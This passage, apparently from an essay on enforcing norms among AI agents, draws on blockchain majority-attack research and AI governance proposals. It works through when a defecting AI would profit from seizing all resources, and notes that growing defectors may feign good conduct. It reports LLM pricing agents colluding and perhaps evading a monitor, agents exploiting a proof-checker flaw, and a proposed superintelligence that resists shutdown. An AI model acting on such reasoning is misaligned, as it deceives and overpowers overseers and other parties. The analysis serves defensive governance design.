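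Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, find that the cost of a majority attack can even be negative. A miner that moves its machines from the public chain to a secret one reduces the number of payments the system can process. Users who want a place in the remaining blocks still offer the same fees, so the attacker can fill its blocks with the best-paying transactions. An attack could then be profitable even if there is nothing to steal. Gans and Halaburda conclude that security has to come partly from outside the system's rules, for example from a fall in the currency's price once people detect an attack.

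Renting computing power from the honest side is especially effective because it also weakens that side. If the defectors have 10 units and the honest sellers have 90, the defectors need more than 80 extra units from outside to gain a majority. If they rent from the honest sellers instead, they need just over 40.

A majority made up of many small owners can be cheaper to corrupt than one with a few large owners. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) takes the reasoning that explains why votes are cheap to buy and applies it to computing power. An attacker has to pay each miner only the income it gives up during the attack, plus its later losses multiplied by the chance that its participation decides the outcome. If that chance is at most 1 percent for each miner, the attacker pays at most a hundredth of those later losses. The attack works only on miners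 who respond to payment, and it fails if honest miners who always refuse hold half the computing power.

Budish offers one explanation for Bitcoin's survival so far. Its miners use specialised chips that have no other use, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also destroy the value of the attacker's chips. When this loss is counted, security is about 2,500 times cheaper. But the honest miners' chips would lose their value too, and some attackers may want a collapse, for example because they have bet on the price falling. Confiscating only the attacker's deposit would avoid this, and *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) examines when a system can do so.

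The argument is weaker for a marketplace that checks who its members are, because it can give each verified owner one vote, so renting computing power adds no votes. AI agents could still use rented computers to attack the marketplace, for example by overloading the servers that publish its verdicts. They can rent general-purpose computers for this without losing anything if the marketplace collapses.

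### The threat of a counterattack

Moroz and colleagues reply that the victim can rent computing power too. Suppose an attacker takes back $10,000 in coins that it had paid to an exchange. The exchange can attack to recover them, the attacker can take them again, and so on. Each attack costs $2,500 and lowers the value of the coins by $1,000. If the exchange gives up, it also loses $1,500 worth of reputation.

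We can solve this game by working backward. By the fifth attack, the coins would be worth only $2,000, less than the attack would cost, so the attacker wouldn't attack again. The exchange knows this and would answer the fourth attack, spending $2,500 to recover coins worth $3,000. The attacker would therefore lose $2,500 on the fourth attack, and so wouldn't launch it. The exchange can then safely answer the third attack, which makes that one pointless too. The same reasoning rules out the second and the first, so nobody attacks and the exchange never has to spend anything. Moroz and colleagues prove that, with price falls of this kind, the threat works whenever the victim's loss of reputation is greater than the fall in the coins' value from one attack.

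Some evidence suggests that such retaliation happens. A monitoring system recorded 18 attacks on four currencies between July 2019 and February 2020, and four of the attacks on Bitcoin Gold appeared to be counterattacks. But Bitcoin Gold's price rose after an attack in January 2020, which casts doubt on the assumption that each attack makes the prize less valuable, though the proof also works if attacks become more expensive instead. The victim must also notice the attack and be ready to respond, which Moroz and colleagues accept is difficult at present.

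Retaliating in kind works better against coin theft than against most other norm violations. If an attacker steals an exchange's coins by rewriting the transaction record, the exchange can recover them by rewriting it again, but a seller can't undo a competitor's false advertising by lying about its own products.

### A safe share or a risky grab

A defector that could win a fight still has to decide whether to start one. Suppose that an AI can expect a share s of all resources if it cooperates, provided nobody else seizes everything, which has a probability q. If it tries to seize everything itself, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise loses all it has. If it simply wants as many resources as possible, it should cooperate when:

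s × q > p

Suppose ten AIs each hold a tenth of the resources, and each expects one rival to attempt a grab. If the others stop 99 percent of grabs, cooperating is worth 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and grabbing is worth 0.01. If they stop only 90 percent, cooperating is worth 0.09 and grabbing is worth 0.10, so deterrence can fail even though the grabber loses everything nine times in ten.

Any chance of success above about 1 percent would tempt an AI with only 1 percent of the resources. A small agent has less to lose than a large one, but it usually has a smaller chance of winning too. Attitudes to risk also matter. If the value of resources to an agent rises with their square root, a tenth of the resources is worth 32 percent as much as all of them. When q is close to 1, an agent with a tenth would therefore need almost a one in three chance of success before it tried. An AI that wants to make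 as many copies of some object as possible might not be cautious in this way.

In the marketplace, a cheater more often risks its future income than everything it owns. Budish gives the standard condition for trust between parties that deal repeatedly. Suppose honest trade earns a seller τ each month, and the seller values next month's income at δ times this month's. Cheating once for a gain of b doesn't pay as long as b is at most τ/(1 − δ). With τ at $1,000 and δ at 0.99, the limit is $100,000. The condition assumes that a cheater is certain to lose its place and can't return under another name.

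Growth can make defection worthwhile later even when it isn't now. Suppose the faster-growing defectors have a tenth of the marketplace's resources today and would have a 5 percent chance of seizing the rest. They do better by keeping the rules, because a safe tenth is worth more to them than a 5 percent chance of everything. Suppose also that their chance would rise to 40 percent once they had a third of the resources. They will reach a third in about 11 years, and a 40 percent chance of everything will then be worth more to them than a safe third. Defectors that expect to grow have a strong reason to behave well until then, so years of good conduct are weak evidence that they are honest.

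Sanctions can also prompt defectors to attempt a grab sooner. If the majority announces that it will cut the defectors' share from 10 percent to 2 percent next year, they will keep only 2 percent if they don't attempt a grab, so a 5 percent chance of taking everything becomes the better choice. The majority would do better to act without warning, to first reduce the chance that a grab succeeds, or to leave the defectors more than 5 percent.

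## Norms that can be enforced without trusting a majority

Honest agents can enforce some norms even without a majority. An agent that can detect a forged payment by itself can refuse it no matter how many others accept it. When agents can't check alone, the group may still be able to prove some violations afterwards, or leave enforcement to someone outside the vote.

### Norms that anyone can check

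Feist's *What everyone gets wrong about 51% attacks* explains how Bitcoin and Ethereum enforce some rules without trusting a majority. Miners with most of the computing power can keep payments out of the record, undo recent blocks and reorder payments. But they can't create more coins than the rules allow, or spend from an account without its private key. Users who run their own full copy of the software check every block and ignore invalid ones, however much computing power went into them. Feist compares this to the separation of powers, since miners decide the order of payments but can't change the rules.

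The protection depends on enough users checking blocks themselves. If that required a $5,000 computer and a very fast connection, only large businesses would do it, and they could agree on new rules among themselves. Simpler software, such as a phone app, may check only which chain has the most support, so a majority can make it accept an invalid block.

Norms for AI agents range from those anyone can check by calculation to those that need judgment. Here are five, starting with the easiest to check.

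| Norm | How an agent can check it | What a hostile majority could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only an account's owner may spend its money | Verify the signature | Block the owner's payments or undo recent ones |
| An agent may spend at most $500 a day | Add up its payments in the shared record | Undo a payment after the goods arrive, so that the agent can spend the money again |
| An agent may claim a theorem only with a machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker | Leave the proof out of the record, or credit it to another agent |
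| A kettle must boil in the advertised time | Buy one and time it | Dismiss the test and acquit the seller |
| Advertisements must not deceive | Judge what buyers will believe | Acquit a liar or convict an honest seller |

Everyone who checks a signature, a payment record or a proof gets the same result, so one honest agent can convince all the others. An agent that has timed how quickly a kettle boils can convince only those who trust it or who buy the kettle and time it themselves. To judge an advertising claim like "our fastest kettle ever", even an agent that owns every model has to decide how buyers will understand it.

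Designers can make a norm easier to check by rewriting it. For example, replacing "spend sensibly" with "spend at most $500 a day" means that checking takes only addition instead of judgment. But an agent can then waste $499 a day without breaking the rule. Even a formal check may require some judgment. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. The checker can also have flaws, like the one the DeepMind agents exploited.

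Checking only allows an agent to reject things. It can't make a hostile majority record a valid payment or list an honest seller.

### Deposits and proof of contradiction

Where agents have to vote, deposits can make it expensive for even a large group to finalize two conflicting decisions. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a system in which votes are proportional to deposits and a decision becomes final once two thirds of the deposits support it. Two conflicting decisions can become final only if voters holding at least a third of the deposits break the voting rules, and the signed votes prove who those voters are, a property called accountable safety. If 100 sellers have each deposited $1,000, each decision needs 67 votes, so if two conflicting decisions become final, at least 34 sellers must have broken the rules, and they lose deposits worth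 at least $34,000 in total.

The culprits don't necessarily vote twice on the same question. Voters in Casper approve checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals in the chain, and each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one. A checkpoint becomes final when two thirds of the deposits link it to the very next one. Casper has two rules:

- A voter must not cast two different votes that end at the same height in the chain.
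- A voter must not cast a vote that spans another of its votes.

Suppose the group has made checkpoint 5 final with votes that link it to checkpoint 6. Attackers then try to make a conflicting checkpoint 9 final on a rival branch. If they use a link that ends at a rival checkpoint 5 or 6, they break the first rule. If they skip both, for example by linking checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 7, they break the second rule, because that link spans the one from 5 to 6. Each link needs votes from the holders of two thirds of the deposits, so the holders of at least a third must have voted for both the group's link and the rival link that conflicts with it.

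Anyone who submits the two signed votes receives a small share of the confiscated deposit. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) notes that a single other voter can do this, so the group doesn't need to vote on guilt. For this one violation, Casper therefore solves both problems in premise 6, because reporting earns a reward and a false report fails when nobody can forge the second signature. However, a hostile majority of those who write the record could leave the evidence out. Buterin and Griffith answer that the honest minority could continue on a separate branch, which they expect users to prefer.

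Small design choices determine whether such proof exists. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined several agreement protocols designed to tolerate up to a third of their members being Byzantine. In a group of 100, the best versions can prove the guilt of 34 culprits from one honest agent's messages, provided that no more than 66 agents are Byzantine. A version of Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance that replaces some signatures with authentication codes, which take less computation, is just as safe in normal use but cannot prove anyone's guilt. The recipient of such a code shares the secret key and could have written the message too, so the code convinces no one else. Sheng and colleagues also proved that protocols designed to tolerate nearly half of their members being Byzantine can expose at most one culprit. This is consistent with the fact that two majorities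 of 50 in a group of 99 may share only one member.

Accountable safety exposes agents that contradict themselves, but not agents that lie consistently. If the ten defectors vote "innocent" in every case and give everyone the same vote, they keep their deposits. If 67 sellers are hostile, they can convict the other 33 of false advertising without signing contradictory votes.

### When deposits can be taken in time

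In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden identify three requirements for punishing an attacker without harming everyone else. Conflicting decisions must leave proof of who caused them, honest members must see that proof before the attacker can withdraw its deposits, and they must then agree on a new record that leaves those deposits out. The paper also proves how large an attacker has to be before no system can guarantee such punishment.

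| Conditions | Attacker's share at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|
| Reliable network, but honest members may be offline | One half |
| Honest members always online, but delays have no known limit | One third |
| Reliable network and honest members always online | Two thirds |

If honest members may be offline, a system has to keep working without them. Half the members could then secretly keep their own record, as if the other half were offline, and publish it later. A newcomer can't tell which half hid its record, so any rule that punishes the attackers would punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. If message delays have no known limit, an attacker with a third of the deposits can get two honest groups to approve conflicting decisions and cash out before the groups learn of the conflict. In both cases, an attacker large enough to cause the conflict can also escape punishment,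 so the deposits add no guarantee.

Deposits add protection when honest members stay online and can reach one another within a known time, even if that takes days or weeks in an emergency. Casper holds a departing voter's deposit for about four months, which leaves time to find and submit evidence. The two-thirds limit applies to systems that must keep running against any attacker with less than a third of the deposits. A system that only needs to keep running against attackers with less than a fifth can punish attackers with up to four fifths, but a group with a fifth of the deposits can then stall it.

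### Why silence is harder to prove

An agent that votes both ways can be identified by its two conflicting signatures, but there is no such evidence against a silent agent, and the network may just be slow. Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025) proved in *Accountable Liveness* that protocols with the usual guarantees can identify the members who stall them only if fewer than half of the members are hostile and the network is unreliable less than half of the time.

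In this method, when a round of voting makes no progress, each member blames others. In a reliable round, no honest member blames another, so a majority can blame only a hostile one. If a majority blames the same member in most rounds, and most rounds were reliable, that member must be hostile. A hostile majority could blame anyone, so enforcing a duty to respond still requires an honest majority. *SoK* (2026), a survey of protocols of this kind, notes that the method doesn't guarantee progress once a third of the members are hostile. It only allows the group to identify and fine the members who blocked progress.

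An outside record doesn't remove this limit. According to *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022), a group in which half the voters are hostile can't identify those who stall it, even with Bitcoin's timestamps, unless it uploads all its blocks in full. But a system that could hold all those blocks could also order the payments, so the group would no longer need its own voters.

Defectors can also be silent towards only a few victims. In *Vigil*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that if B complains of hearing nothing from A, outsiders can't tell whether A sent nothing or B is lying. They prove that in a group of 100 designed to tolerate 33 Byzantine agents, a lone defector can ignore up to 33 honest agents without anyone being able to prove it. Lowering the number of accusers needed for a conviction would endanger honest members. When 2 percent of messages were lost, 91.2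 percent of honest members were falsely convicted if a conviction required accusations from just over a third of the group, compared with 0.002 percent if it required a majority.

Buterin and Griffith propose fining silent voters without proof of guilt. In this "inactivity leak", voters that miss votes gradually lose their deposits, until those still voting hold the two thirds of remaining deposits needed to make decisions. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers with equal deposits fall silent and lose 1 percent of their remaining deposits per round. The other 60 can make decisions again after 29 rounds. But the leak also fines honest sellers whose connection has failed. If the network splits in two, each side may drain the other's deposits on its own copy of the record until both can reach final, conflicting decisions, without anyone provably breaking the rules.

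### Published rules and automatic sanctions

Groups can also rely on an enforcer that doesn't depend on members' votes. The simplest is an authority that registers members, but registration doesn't stop a member from lying after joining.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing agents with a published rulebook that software enforces. The rulebook lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public data. Another, the Controller, imposes only the sanctions in the rulebook and keeps a permanent log. A sanction must outweigh what an agent gains by breaking the rule, so that even an agent with bad goals does best by complying.

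Pierucci and colleagues argue that a rulebook is easier to verify than the agents themselves. Testing 100 agents singly and in pairs takes 5,050 tests, while the rulebook needs checking only once, however many agents join. A single check seems too optimistic, because a new agent may find a loophole that the earlier ones missed. Their proof that agents do better by complying also covers only one agent deviating at a time, and it assumes that every violation leads to a sanction.

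A companion paper with the same main title, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tested the idea on pricing agents. Two firms run by language models sold two goods, and the price of each good fell as the firms produced more of it. The firms could collude without exchanging messages by each leaving one good to the other. The experiment used three small models from 2025, alone and in mixed pairs. It had 90 runs under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a rulebook with sanctions. Under the rulebook, fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

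| | No rules | Written ban | Rulebook with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. The sanctions reduced collusion for every model and pair. There was no honest majority, since both firms tended to collude and would have acquitted each other in a vote.

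The threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The results may also overstate how much competition improved, because the Oracle looked for firms that specialised in one good and goods that one firm dominated, and the collusion score measured the same two things. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in other ways. Profits fell by 16 percent, but fines accounted for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and more capable agents would probably do so faster.

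The Oracle in this experiment used fixed calculations on public data, with no language model, so anyone with the same data and rulebook could repeat its calculations and expose a sanction that the rules didn't allow. The design's greatest strength is that agents don't have to trust the enforcer any more than they trust one another. But this depends on replacing "do not collude" with limits on market shares, and no similar calculation can determine whether an advertisement is deceptive. To judge advertisements, the Oracle would need a language model, like the verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, and a clever defector might mislead that model.

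### Appeals to people

A human court of appeal could handle cases the rulebook's writers did not foresee. Even 99 hostile sellers couldn't outvote it, and its judges probably wouldn't share all the agents' blind spots.

However, people may be too slow to stop cheating that spreads within minutes, as it did in the DeepMind swarm. Hostile sellers could also flood the court. If 100 sellers each file 10 appeals a day and a judge can decide 20, the court needs 50 judges. A fee for failed appeals would reduce appeals, but it might deter a small seller with a good case. The judges could also misjudge what they read. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which training models on human feedback made their wrong answers more persuasive. Appeals to human judges therefore work best when there are few cases, the decisions can wait, and the judges can examine evidence other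 than the agents' own arguments.

### A single dominant enforcer

Courts and rulebooks can't stop a defector strong enough to ignore them. One proposed solution is an enforcer stronger than everyone else. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does little besides protect people and their property.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies this idea to space settlement. If one settlement attacked another in a distant galaxy, their neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. Every probe that leaves the solar system would therefore have to carry a superintelligent AI that remains more powerful than anyone in the new settlement. The AI would enforce a short code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would monitor large industrial sites and the construction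 of new superintelligent AIs, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself.

This design's strongest advantage is that it needs no honest majority, or even any honest inhabitants. It would also prevent violations, which matters when the first one could leave nobody to punish it. However, Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. The surveillance would have to be extensive, and a badly written code might stay in force forever. If all the night-watchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every settlement. Using different designs would limit the damage from each bug but make it more likely that at least one design has a bug, which is the same trade-off as between uniform and varied sellers. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the night-watchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

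An earlier proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, has a similar AI keep the peace on Earth. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of superintelligent AIs that don't answer to it. To avoid permanent rule, the major powers could change its duties or retire it by consensus. But the AI would have to resist any other attempt to change it or shut it down. If it misunderstood what counts as consensus, it might resist a legitimate attempt, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

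Both proposals assume that developers can build at least one superintelligent AI that reliably does what it should. Enforcement by a majority was attractive partly because it didn't require any particular AI to be reliable. The earlier proposal suggests having one system decide what to do, a second check that the decision is within the rules, and a third carry it out. This would make a single failure less dangerous, but only if the systems don't share a flaw or collude, the problems behind premises 2 and 5.
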